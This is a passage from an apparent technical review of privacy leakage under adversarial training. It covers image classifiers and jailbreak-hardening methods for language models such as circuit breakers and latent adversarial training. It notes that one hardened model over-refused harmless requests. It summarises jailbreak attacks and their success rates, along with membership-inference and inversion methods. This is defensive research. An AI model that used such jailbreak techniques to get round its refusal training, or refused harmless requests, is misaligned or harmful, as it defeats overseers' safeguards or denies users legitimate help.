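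After robustness on new images peaks, further training makes the model's behaviour on its training images more distinctive without improving that robustness. Early stopping ends training near the peak, or keeps the version of the model saved there. Rice and colleagues found that this reduces robust overfitting. It should therefore remove some of the leakage without reducing robustness. Some of the leakage that experimenters attribute to adversarial training may come from training for too long.

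More training data also helps, because a model trained on more examples depends less on each one. But adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training to generalise equally well, as Schmidt and colleagues proved for their simple setting. In Hayes's calculation, a training set large enough to make the ordinary gap negligible can still leave a substantial adversarial gap.

### Leakage under a stronger attack

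Hayes assumed a single threshold for all records because giving each record its own changed the attack's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Song, Shokri and Mittal's 2019 study also relied on single thresholds and average accuracy, which can hide leakage from the most exposed records.

Li and colleagues retested adversarially trained classifiers with LiRA and still found more leakage than from ordinary ones. The table compares two later sets of LiRA results to help judge the size of the effect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* covers classifiers without adversarial training, and Luo and Li cover robust ones. Each figure is the percentage of training images that LiRA identified while wrongly flagging one in a thousand images from outside the training set.

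| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3 | 15.8 | *Revisiting the LiRA* |
| Ordinary, strong regularisation | 2.7 | 3.1 | *Revisiting the LiRA* |
| Strong regularisation and pretraining on other images | 0.5 | 2.4 | *Revisiting the LiRA* |
| TRADES adversarial training | 12.1 | 52.6 | Luo and Li |
| PGD adversarial training | 20.3 | 67.2 | Luo and Li |

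Both studies trained each classifier on about 30,000 images, but the comparison is rough because they used different networks and different numbers of reference models, and Luo and Li's table has no ordinary classifier as a control. PGD training was associated with about twice the leakage of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and about four times on CIFAR-100. TRADES added little leakage on CIFAR-10.

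TRADES also leaked less than PGD while making classifiers more robust. On CIFAR-10, Luo and Li's TRADES classifier correctly labelled 44.4 per cent of perturbed test images, against 36.0 per cent for PGD, and it also did better on CIFAR-100. A more robust classifier therefore doesn't always leak more, since leakage also depends on how it was made robust.

The second and third rows of the table show how much leakage depends on ordinary training choices. The basic CIFAR-10 classifier's average test loss was 71 times its training loss, even with early stopping, because it was extremely confident about images it had trained on. Its accuracy, 99.9 per cent on training images and 93.6 per cent on test images, taken alone, would suggest only mild overfitting. Strong regularisation cut the loss ratio to 1.9 and slightly raised test accuracy. It combined more varied distortions of the training images,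 random disabling of parts of the network during training, and a heavier penalty on large parameters. Starting from a network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection raised test accuracy to 97 per cent and brought LiRA close to random guessing.

The same study gives reasons to doubt the remaining hits. Earlier evaluations chose LiRA's cut-off using the target model's own training records, which a real attacker doesn't have. This study set it using only reference models and aimed to flag one non-member in 100,000. Against the regularised CIFAR-10 classifier, the actual rate averaged 33 in 100,000 and varied greatly between targets. About 91 per cent of the flagged records would be members if one in ten candidate records were members, but only about 67 per cent if one in a hundred were. Against the overfitted basic classifiers, though, hits stayed reliable. Adversarially trained classifiers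 tend to overfit even more, so they may behave more like the basic ones, but the study did not include any.

### Countermeasures for robust classifiers

DeMem, Luo and Li's own method, targets the records that a model memorises most. They define a record's memorisation score as the probability that the model labels it correctly when trained on it, minus the same probability when trained without it. Computing this for every record takes thousands of models. Records with high scores tend to have high losses, however (the correlation was 0.50 on CIFAR-100 training images and 0.78 on test images), so DeMem uses the loss as a stand-in:

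total loss = usual loss + λ × variance of the losses in the current batch

The parameter λ controls the strength of the penalty. With PGD on CIFAR-10, DeMem reduced the share of members that LiRA identified from 6.1 to 1.9 per cent at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. With TRADES, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, DeMem reduced the share from 12.1 to 8.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 52.6 to 47.8 per cent on CIFAR-100.

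The method reduced robustness somewhat. For TRADES on CIFAR-100, accuracy on perturbed test images fell by about two points, from only 18.9 per cent. The method also left most of the leakage in place on CIFAR-100. Ordinary regularisation reduced leakage much more in non-robust classifiers, but the results are not directly comparable because adversarial training already makes the training data harder to fit.

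Differential privacy reduces accuracy far more. Its usual form in machine learning limits the size of each record's gradient, which determines how far the record can move the parameters, and then adds random noise. When Luo and Li combined it with PGD training on CIFAR-10, accuracy on perturbed test images fell from 36.0 to 23.9 per cent, in addition to the collapse in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 50.9 to 31.3 per cent and accuracy on perturbed images from 15.8 to 13.2 per cent. The noise had a standard deviation of only a twentieth of the gradient limit, and a strong formal guarantee would normally require much more. Their LiRA comparison does not include these classifiers, so the privacy benefit is unknown.

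He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect a conflict between robustness and privacy. They compare the largest gradient any record can produce under adversarial training with the largest under ordinary training. The ratio is usually above 1, so a single record can move the parameters further under adversarial training. Sampling records in random batches provides some differential privacy by itself, and they prove a guarantee of this kind that weakens as the ratio grows. A weaker guarantee allows more leakage but does not prove that an attacker can obtain it, so the theorem is compatible with the cases in which Hayes found less leakage.

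### Reconstructing what the training images look like

The trade-off looks different for model inversion, which reconstructs the typical appearance of a class or a person. In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers. Two were trained normally, and the third had the same design as one of those but was trained on adversarial examples. The simplest of their three attacks starts with a plain grey image and repeatedly changes its pixels to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class.

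The attack took three steps to produce an image that the ordinary classifier of the same design labelled a bird, and the resulting images were mostly repetitive patterns. It took 1,136 steps against the robust classifier, but the image was recognisable. Almost any starting image is close to an adversarial example for an ordinary classifier, and the attack reaches one before it produces anything bird-like. Adversarial training removes many of these nearby examples, so the attack has to add features that people can also see.

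Mejia and colleagues measured the distance in pixel values from each reconstruction to the most similar training image. The average was 82 for the robust classifier and 97 for the ordinary one of the same design. This is weak evidence about individual records. The researchers used each classifier's internal features to choose the most similar image, and they could not tell whether an attack had recovered a particular image or the general look of its class. Backgrounds appeared in the reconstructions mainly when most images of a class shared them, such as water behind boats. The robust classifier had also trained for twice as many passes over the data and showed a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so robustness was not the only difference between the two.

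Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested whether memorisation explains this kind of leakage. They trained a face classifier on randomly shuffled labels, so that it could fit the data only by memorising each photograph. Its accuracy was 99.6 per cent on training images but only 0.1 per cent on test images, and inversion failed. An attacker who knew the shuffled labels could have inferred membership almost trivially, by checking whether the classifier reproduced them. In the reverse experiment, they deleted about 98 per cent of the pixels in every training image before training. An independent face classifier still identified the right person in 59 per cent of the reconstructions, compared with 63 per cent for a model of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

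Torp and colleagues propose an explanation based on the features a classifier uses. Some features, such as the shape of a face, are visible to people and survive small perturbations. Others help with classification but are too faint to see, and a small perturbation can destroy them. The researchers measured inversion and robustness for undefended classifiers and three privacy defences. A formula based on clean accuracy and accuracy under perturbations of different sizes explained about 95 per cent of the variation in leakage, though it did not fit defences that disrupt the gradients an inversion attack follows. They then reversed adversarial training by rewarding classifiers for using the fragile features, and the share of faces that the evaluator recognised fell from 84 to 6.5 per cent. This intervention is stronger evidence for their explanation than the correlation is.

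In a follow-up paper, Smith and colleagues argued that most of those exceptions were due to weak attacks. Against one defence that disrupts gradients, the standard attack produced recognisable faces 10.5 per cent of the time. A different loss function and a tenfold larger step size raised this to 69.2 per cent, which showed that the classifier still held information the standard attack had failed to extract.

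Adversarially trained classifiers looked like exceptions for another reason. The standard evaluator had ordinary training, so it may miss the visible features that attackers recover from a robust classifier. Smith and colleagues rescored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained evaluator. These are the percentages recognised on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, under the standard attack:

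| Classifier attacked | Ordinary evaluator | Robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3 | 46.3 |
| Adversarial training, smaller budget | 67.6 | 93.4 |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0 | 90.1 |

Adversarial training seems to protect people's faces according to the ordinary evaluator, but to expose them according to the robust one. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator as the correct measure. A robust evaluator might favour reconstructions from robust classifiers because it uses similar features to those classifiers, and an ordinary evaluator might undervalue the same reconstructions. A third measure, the distance between reconstructed and real faces according to a separate face-recognition network, does not resolve the disagreement. Under the standard attack, the undefended classifier's reconstructions rank between those of the two robust classifiers, and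 under the adapted attacks they are the closest to the real faces.

The robustness formula's fit rose from 0.32 to 0.74 partly because its coefficients were recalculated. With the recalculated coefficients, the fit was already 0.60 under the standard attack and evaluator, so better attacks and the robust evaluator account only for the rise from 0.60 to 0.74. The relationship extends further than Torp and colleagues had thought, but it leaves a good deal of variation between classifiers unexplained.

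### Predicting the side effects of a defence

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) tried to bring such findings into one framework. They conjecture that a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to others mainly through overfitting and memorisation. They treat overfitting as a property of the whole model and memorisation as specific to a single record. Using small artificial datasets, they showed that either can occur without the other, although real models usually have both.

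The framework then lists factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, and asks how each relates to a given defence and a given risk. For adversarial training and membership inference, the main entries are these:

| Factor | Link with adversarial training | Link with membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training set | Makes the defence more effective | Lowers the risk |
| Larger model | Makes the defence more effective | Raises the risk |
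| Reliance on features that stay stable when the data change | Increases | Lowers the risk |
| Distance of training records from the decision boundary | Increases | Lowers the risk |
| Difference between outputs on training and unseen records | Increases | Raises the risk |

Some of the factors imply more risk and others less, and the framework gives no weights for combining them. Duddu and colleagues classify the overall effect as an increase in risk, but they base this on experiments such as Song, Shokri and Mittal's rather than on the factors. The last factor also nearly restates the result, because membership inference exploits differences between a model's outputs on training records and on unseen ones. The framework links memorisation with better reconstruction, but the classifier in the shuffled-label experiment memorised almost everything without becoming easy to invert. The table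 is therefore more useful as a list of conditions to control in an experiment than as a way to predict its outcome.

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing such side effects with common code. They did not measure how adversarial training affects membership inference, but their baseline tests support the importance of overfitting. A well-trained classifier of celebrity photographs resisted LiRA, and they had to overfit a different network on purpose to reproduce the attack's earlier success.

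Waheed and colleagues tested how adversarial training affects attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden characteristic such as race or sex from the model's outputs. On census records, the attacker's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points for both characteristics, even with the largest perturbation budget. On face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 67 to 72 per cent at one budget and fell back to 68 at a larger one, while accuracy for sex fell slightly. Accuracy for race varied by several points between repeated runs, and the face classifiers had not become very robust, so they drew no firm conclusion.

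Their results for model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy on the original's answers, were clearer. On the face photographs, copies agreed with the original on 88 per cent of inputs at the smallest budget and on nearly all of them at the largest. However, the share of inputs that both classified correctly fell from 84 to 66 per cent, because the original became less accurate. The copies may have matched so well because robust classifiers have simpler decision boundaries, or because these classifiers had trained poorly.

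## What jailbreak hardening trains a language model to do

Hardening methods for language models grew out of the adversarial training of image classifiers. Unlike that training, they attack different records, reward a different kind of answer, and usually add a loss term to keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. How much of the evidence from classifiers should apply to language models depends on these differences.

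In the descriptions of all the methods below, x is a harmful prompt, r is a refusal, and h is a harmful answer to x. An ordinary prompt is u, and a helpful answer to it is b. The probability that the model in training answers x with r is p(r | x), and p₀(r | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model.

### Training on attack prompts

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, published a collection of harmful requests for testing models, together with a defence called R2D2. R2D2 is now mostly of historical interest, but later methods kept the structure of its loss. It starts from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, and a pool of 180 test cases, each pairing a harmful prompt with a harmful target answer. An automated search called GCG alters the prompts to make the target answers more probable. Because a full search takes about 20 minutes per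 prompt, R2D2 keeps the same pool throughout training and improves eight prompts slightly at each of 500 steps. It also resets a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The model then trains on this loss, where x′ is the altered prompt:

loss = −log p(r | x′) − log(1 − p(h | x′)) − log p(b | u)

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful answer. The third is ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large collection of instructional dialogues. Without it, the model could satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything. The algorithm updates the model's parameters without targeting any particular part of the network.

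R2D2 trains on each of its 180 harmful test cases about 22 times, over 500 steps of eight cases each. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, took larger settings of 2,000 steps with 32 harmful examples in each batch from the released code. If the pool was still 180 cases, training used each one more than 350 times.

GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of requests against a model trained to resist it, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat. But Xhonneux and colleagues found that the trained model had partly learned to recognise the phrasing of the harmful prompts. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and it answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests written as blunt commands. This overfitting to the style of the hardening data would not by itself reveal which prompts the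 data contained, because the model would respond the same way to an unseen prompt in that style.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. Words can only change in jumps, but embeddings can change by any amount, so an opponent can attack them with projected gradient descent, as it would attack pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues built continuous adversarial training (CAT) on this. For each harmful prompt, ten steps of the search look for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most probable, without moving any token's embedding by more than ε. For their three 7-billion-parameter models, ε was between 5 and 7.5 per cent of the average size of an embedding. The model then trains on the perturbed prompt:

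loss = −½ log p(r | x + δ) + ½ log p(h | x + δ) − log p(b | u)

The second term, log p, differs from its counterpart in R2D2, −log(1 − p). Once the harmful answer is improbable, R2D2's term is close to zero and has almost no further effect, whereas log p keeps falling as p shrinks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that log p tended to dominate training and produced models that stopped answering harmless requests, so they set cut-offs to stop training from pushing either adversarial term too far. The cut-offs should also limit how closely the model fits individual hardening examples, although the researchers did not choose them for privacy.

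CAT's adversarial training paired each harmful prompt from HarmBench with the same refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that", and included seven UltraChat dialogues for every harmful prompt. The reported step counts imply about 1,200 harmful prompts, and most models were trained on each one five times. Training left the original weights unchanged and updated only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to every linear layer.

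A variant called CAPO uses no ordinary dialogues. It measures how far the model has moved towards refusing, relative to the original:

m = log[p(r | x + δ) / p₀(r | x)] − log[p(h | x + δ) / p₀(h | x)]

loss = (m − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when m is 2, which means the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer are about seven times the original odds. Raising them further does not lower the loss. This limit makes overfitting less likely, but CAPO also makes 20 passes over its harmful prompts, which makes it more likely. On Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters, CAPO cut GCG's success rate from 70 to 17.5 per cent. The same fine-tuning without perturbations cut it by only 2.5 percentage points, so nearly all the protection came from training against the perturbations.

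*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) extends CAT and CAPO by giving more weight to the hardening examples on which the model does worst. The model could then memorize unusual examples more strongly. But Luo and Li's DeMem penalty also gives hard records more weight, and it reduced leakage from classifiers. Such weighting could therefore either increase or decrease leakage from language models.

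### Why this protects against real prompts

Chatbot users can enter text but not perturbed embeddings, so it is not obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should stop jailbreaks. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied this question in a linear transformer, a simplified model. Its prompt contains worked examples of a linear function followed by a new input, and the model must predict the output. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples. At test time, an attacker alters the last few examples themselves, much as a jailbreak might add text to the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the model's error under this attack, and the bound falls as training allows larger perturbations.

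The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Robustness is best when these values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore added the variance of the singular values to CAT's loss as a penalty, which gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models and six attacks. The penalty can work only by changing the embedding matrix, which processes every text the model reads, including any it memorised in pretraining.

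The theory covers a much simpler model than a chatbot and may not carry over to text. *SecPO* (2026) tested embedding perturbations as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It compared them with training on fixed attack text using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. In six configurations with perturbed embeddings, 2.2 to 7.0 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.8 per cent with the fixed text. The tests covered only one model, and prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. But they suggest that a model's stability around perturbed embeddings can differ from its stability around altered text, so a membership test should try both.

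### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper, to the activations that the model computes between its input and its output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version, in which the opponent aims for a specific harmful answer. They generated the harmful prompts with one language model, the harmful answers with a second and the refusals with a third. The opponent perturbs the activations at the prompt's tokens in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a size limit for each layer. Writing p_δ for the model's probabilities under the perturbation, the opponent and the model minimise opposite losses:

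opponent's loss = −log p_δ(h | x) − log(1 − p_δ(r | x))

model's loss = −log p_δ(r | x) − log(1 − p_δ(h | x)) + retention term

The retention term always uses unperturbed prompts from UltraChat. For Llama 2, it was the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p(b | u). For Llama 3, it was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and trained models' predictions, which is zero when their next-token probabilities are identical. The KL version should leak less about the retention data, because it trains the model to keep its original predictions on the dialogues, whereas ordinary fine-tuning trains it to predict their actual text. The equations do not restrict which weights can change.

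In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the start of the model's answer. The method, combined with embedding perturbations, reduced the success rate of these attacks on Llama 3 8B from 48.8 to 6.8 per cent. Refusal training without perturbations reduced it to 13.5 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues had hoped the method would remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful answers, but they say their results do not confirm this.

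Pushing every prompt towards a prewritten harmful answer covers only a narrow range of failures. Real jailbreaks also produce role play, computer code or answers in other languages. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, therefore let the opponent choose several directions in which to shift the activations of an early layer, with no target answer. For each direction, they measure the average change it causes at a later layer across a batch of harmful prompts. The opponent maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix of these changes. The norm is large when each direction has a strong effect that is consistent across prompts and when different directions have different effects. The model then trains on this loss, where p_v gives its probabilities under one of the shifts:

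loss = −log p_v(r | x) + KL[p₀(· | u), p_v(· | u)]

Training changes only low-rank adapters. Two features of the method matter for leakage. The opponent fits its directions to a whole batch instead of to each prompt, so training does less to make the model stable around single records. But the retention term also applies the shifts to ordinary prompts, which trains the model to be stable around those. In this respect the method resembles the TRADES defence for classifiers.

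### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, have no opponent in training at all. Instead, they change the activations that the model computes while it reads or writes harmful text. If a(s) stands for the trained model's activations on a harmful text s, a(w) for its activations on an ordinary text w, and a₀ for the original model's activations, the loss at step t of T is:

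loss = α(1 − t/2T) · max[0, cos(a₀(s), a(s))] + α(t/2T) · |a₀(w) − a(w)|

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are perpendicular to their original direction. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. α sets the overall strength of both terms. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

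An uncensored language model generated the harmful prompts and answers. The texts to retain came from UltraChat and from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, they also included extra refusals. Training ran for 150 steps in batches of 16. It compared activations at layers 10 and 20 and changed only adapters in layers 0 to 20.

The Mistral model trained with circuit breakers resisted a wider range of attacks than R2D2, whose training included GCG attacks but not TAP-Transfer. GCG succeeded on 11.2 per cent of requests against the circuit-breaker model and 7.8 per cent against R2D2. TAP-Transfer succeeded on 17.5 per cent against the circuit-breaker model and 68.7 per cent against R2D2.

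### Safe Unlearning

Safe Unlearning also trains without jailbreak prompts. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, randomly chose 100 of HarmBench's 200 standard requests and generated a harmful answer and a refusal with reasons for each. They added 1,000 UltraChat dialogues and trained all the model's parameters on this loss:

loss = −α log σ(−β log[p(h | x) / p₀(h | x)]) − γ log p(r | x) − log p(b | u)

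α and γ weight the terms, β controls how sharply the first one responds, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the original model. As that probability falls, the term approaches zero and its effect on the weights fades, so training does not push the probability down at full strength forever. The other two terms teach the refusal and preserve ordinary answers.

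The training also affected harmful answers that it had not included, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues call a ripple effect. The unlearning methods they tested, including circuit breakers, cut jailbreak success on the other 100 requests from more than 70 per cent to below 10 per cent against most attacks. They attribute this to harmful answers sharing phrases and steps, and to the original model already representing those answers in similar ways.

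### The two objectives compared

R2D2, CAT and targeted latent adversarial training replace nearly every part of the min-max objective used for classifiers:

| Part of the objective | Robust classifier | Hardened language model |
|---|---|---|
| Records the opponent attacks | Usually every training image | Only the harmful prompts |
| Opponent's aim | Raise the loss on the correct label | Make a chosen harmful answer more probable |
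| Answer that training rewards | The image's own label | A refusal, sometimes identical for every prompt |
| Answer that training penalises | No separate term | The harmful answer |
| Other behaviour | No separate term in the basic version | Kept near the original by a retention term |
| Starting point | Often random weights | A pretrained model |

How much a model memorises during hardening depends heavily on which answers the training rewards. To fit CIFAR-10, a classifier has to separate images with ten different labels, and it may need to remember individual images near a boundary. A language model that always gives the same refusal can succeed by learning a general rule for recognising harmful requests. In the extreme case, it would refuse every request, and its refusals would reveal nothing about its hardening data. Individually worded refusals, such as those used in Safe Unlearning,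 give the model more to memorise about each record.

The stability is also narrower than a classifier's because these attacks push the language model towards one harmful answer, while an attack on a classifier may aim for any wrong label. The perturbation they produce may not be the one that makes the refusal least probable, so training does not guarantee that the model will refuse under every perturbation of the same size. Starting from a pretrained model may reduce leakage further, as it did for classifiers without adversarial training.

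### What to expect for hardening data

The classifier mechanism should apply most directly to the hardening data, because training makes the model's responses stable around those prompts in particular. The hardening dataset is also small and its examples are repeated, both of which favour memorisation. If hardened language models closely resemble classifiers in this respect, they should refuse a prompt from their hardening data more reliably than a comparable new one, and the difference should be larger when an attacker perturbs both prompts the way training did.

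Hardening raises the model's loss on harmful answers, so those in the hardening data should have unusually high losses. An attack that looks for low losses would wrongly classify them as absent from the data. Circuit breakers never directly train the model to reproduce a harmful answer, but they alter the model's activations on it, which could still reveal that the answer was in the hardening data.

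The Safe Unlearning experiments allow a rough check, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues split the 200 requests at random and tested both halves. The table gives the average loss on harmful answers and the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The loss is calculated as the logarithm of the reported perplexity. The control models were trained only on the ordinary dialogues.

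| Model | Loss, requests in training | Loss, unseen requests | PAIR success, requests in training (%) | PAIR success, unseen requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, control | 0.67 | 0.61 | 74 | 73 |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 9.97 | 9.98 | 14 | 19 |
| Mistral, Safe Unlearning | 13.66 | 13.55 | 17 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1, control | 0.59 | 0.54 | 67 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1, circuit breakers | 14.48 | 14.38 | 7 | 7 |
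| Llama 3.1, Safe Unlearning | 14.36 | 13.29 | 14 | 15 |

Most of the effect of this training extends to unseen requests. An attacker who guessed that a request was in the training set whenever the model resisted PAIR on it would flag 83 per cent of members and 74 per cent of non-members for the Mistral model with Safe Unlearning. That is a membership advantage of 9 percentage points, compared with 49 for the equivalent rule against the robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The 9-point difference may be due to chance, since each half had only 100 requests and the Llama control, which had trained on neither half, showed a difference of 13 points.

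One possible exception is the loss of the Llama model with Safe Unlearning, which was 1.08 higher for requests in training than for unseen ones, compared with 0.05 in the control. This difference is in the direction expected from the objective, and an attacker might be able to identify training requests by their high losses. But these figures are averages over 100 answers and don't show how much the losses of the two groups overlap.

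The comparison is limited because neither method trains against an adversary. It suggests that a large robustness gap is less likely for hardening in general, but the classifier mechanism could still appear in CAT or latent adversarial training, which do. Testing for it would require the same random split, with embeddings or activations perturbed at test time.

### What to expect for pretraining data

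For pretraining data, the adversarial term gives no direct reason for a larger loss gap, because it contains only harmful prompts and their answers. The gap changes only if hardening affects pretraining text and comparable unseen text differently:

change in loss gap = average change in loss on unseen text − average change in loss on pretraining text

If hardening raises the loss on both by 0.1, for example, the gap between the two losses stays the same. The retention term should also keep both changes small, at least for text that resembles the retained dialogues. Pages of a novel or a code file may not resemble them, in which case the term protects that text less from side effects.

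Extraction is more sensitive than average loss to small changes in token probabilities. If a model gives each token of a memorised 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it has about a 61 per cent chance of producing the whole passage. At 0.97 per token, the chance is about 22 per cent, although the average loss has risen by only 0.02. A small change in shared weights could therefore make a passage much harder or much easier to extract. Reproducing memorised text depends on precise predictions, so a change unrelated to that text seems more likely to weaken the model's recall than to strengthen it. Hardening can also change how a model responds to a prefix, which could make memorised text easier or harder to elicit without changing how much the model stores.

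Through the ripple effect, such shifts can reach text outside the hardening data, but they depend on how similar that text is to the data. After Safe Unlearning, the probability of one word in an answer about hiring a hitman, a request absent from training, fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of the first word in an answer about Japanese business etiquette fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also asked 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works. The Llama model still gave detailed, useful answers to 97 per cent of them and the Mistral model to 99 per cent. A model can explain a water supply without remembering any source word for word, so this test would not detect changes in verbatim memorisation. Passages that resemble harmful answers, such as descriptions of crimes or explosives, are the most likely to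 change.

### Where these predictions could fail

Safe Unlearning updates all the weights, which gives hardening more ways to disturb memorised text. Adapters reduce the number of values that training can adjust, but an adapter in every layer still affects all the text the model processes, not just harmful prompts. Even circuit breakers change layers that all text passes through.

Long training could make the hardening data more exposed than the Safe Unlearning results suggest. Robust classifiers start to overfit partway through training, and R2D2's settings allow the same test cases to be repeated hundreds of times. CAPO makes fewer passes over its data (20), and its loss has a stopping point, but it includes no ordinary dialogues to preserve the model's other behaviour.

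Hardening data also overlaps with pretraining data if the retention term reuses pretraining text. In experiments on removing knowledge from models, Sheshadri and colleagues used Wikipedia text for retention, which many language models will already have been trained on. Fine-tuning on such text repeats it and could strengthen memorisation, whereas a KL term would mainly preserve what the model already predicts. The retention term of Chen and colleagues adversarially perturbs ordinary prompts, so it would also perturb any reused text.

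Finally, the refused content may be memorised text. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted works and counts these attacks as successful only if the output contains the protected text. Zou and colleagues suggest using circuit breakers to block private or copyrighted material, and Sheshadri and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to the Harry Potter books. Here the hardening loss acts directly on pretraining text and should make it harder to extract. Membership inference may not become harder, though, because an unusually high loss on a well-known passage could reveal that the model had been trained to suppress it.

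## Leakage of the examples used for hardening

Language models reveal some of the data used to align them. Researchers have detected preference pairs in models' training data and recovered alignment prompts. They have also identified training examples of the separate classifiers that screen users' messages. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning, so it gives a baseline for hardening but does not show whether adversarial training increases leakage.

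### Whose data could leak

Leakage of some published hardening datasets would expose nobody, because language models wrote the harmful prompts and answers, as they did for Sheshadri and colleagues and for Zou and colleagues. A commercial developer can also draw on its users' conversations, which include real jailbreak attempts and messages about self-harm. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) notes that large providers often collect preference data continuously from user interactions. Anyone who could infer membership in such data might learn that a person had sent a particular message, and perhaps that the developer had labelled it harmful.

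Leakage can also harm the annotators who choose the better of two answers. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, point out that an annotator's choice between two answers to a political or ethical question may reveal their beliefs, even if the question and both answers are public.

The prompts used for hardening can be trade secrets. Leakage could also weaken the hardening, because an attacker who could tell which jailbreaks a developer had trained against would know to try others.

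### Training on preference pairs directly

Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they first train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, on the pairs. The language model then learns to write answers that score well, usually through an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. If y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, and p₀ gives the probabilities of the model before this training, the loss is:

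loss = −log σ( β log[p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The wording of both answers directly affects the language model's weights under DPO, but under PPO it can affect them only through the reward model's scores, which carry much less information.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed a membership inference attack around the two ratios in this loss:

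score = p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) − p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)

A high score means the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, as it would if it had trained on the pair. The attacker needs a reference model to calculate p₀. Feng and colleagues mostly used the model from just before preference training, but a related model of a different size also worked well.

The attack was tested on Mistral 7B, using Stack Exchange questions that each had a higher-voted and a lower-voted answer. Its AUC was 0.93 after DPO and 0.52, close to guessing, after PPO. The PPO model also received a higher average score from the reward model, so its apparent privacy did not come from failing to learn the task.

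The difference almost disappeared on an easier task, in which the model learned to prefer positive film reviews. The attack's AUC on Mistral was 0.56 after DPO and 0.51 after PPO. After a fifth of one pass through the data, the DPO model could tell preferred from rejected reviews more than 90 per cent of the time. Because a general rule already worked, memorising individual pairs would have added little. The smallest GPT-2 model generalised less well, and the attack on its DPO version reached an AUC of 0.77 on the same reviews.

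This contrast matters for hardening, where the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful. Recognising a blatantly harmful request may be as easy for a modern model as recognising a positive review. Ambiguous requests and unusual jailbreaks are harder to recognise, so they may leak more. The attack can also use the rejected answer alone, by checking whether the model gives it an unusually low probability. On Stack Exchange, this gave an AUC of 0.76. An attacker could use the same method to test whether a harmful answer was in the hardening data.

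Feng and colleagues reported only AUC, so their results do not show how many pairs an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

### What passes through a reward model

Pappu and colleagues used a code completion task to measure whether models could reproduce their alignment data. They had a language model write 6,554 short Python programs to test two kinds of memorisation. In about 3,500 programs, they checked whether the trained model could fill in a missing line of code. In the rest, they checked whether it could reproduce file paths, some of which they had replaced with invented paths containing people's names.

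They counted an example as memorised if the model's completion differed from the original by at most a tenth of its characters and the completion of a control model not trained on the programs differed by more. Comparing against the control model excludes lines that any competent programmer could guess. They also removed very short targets and targets that the model could copy from the surrounding code.

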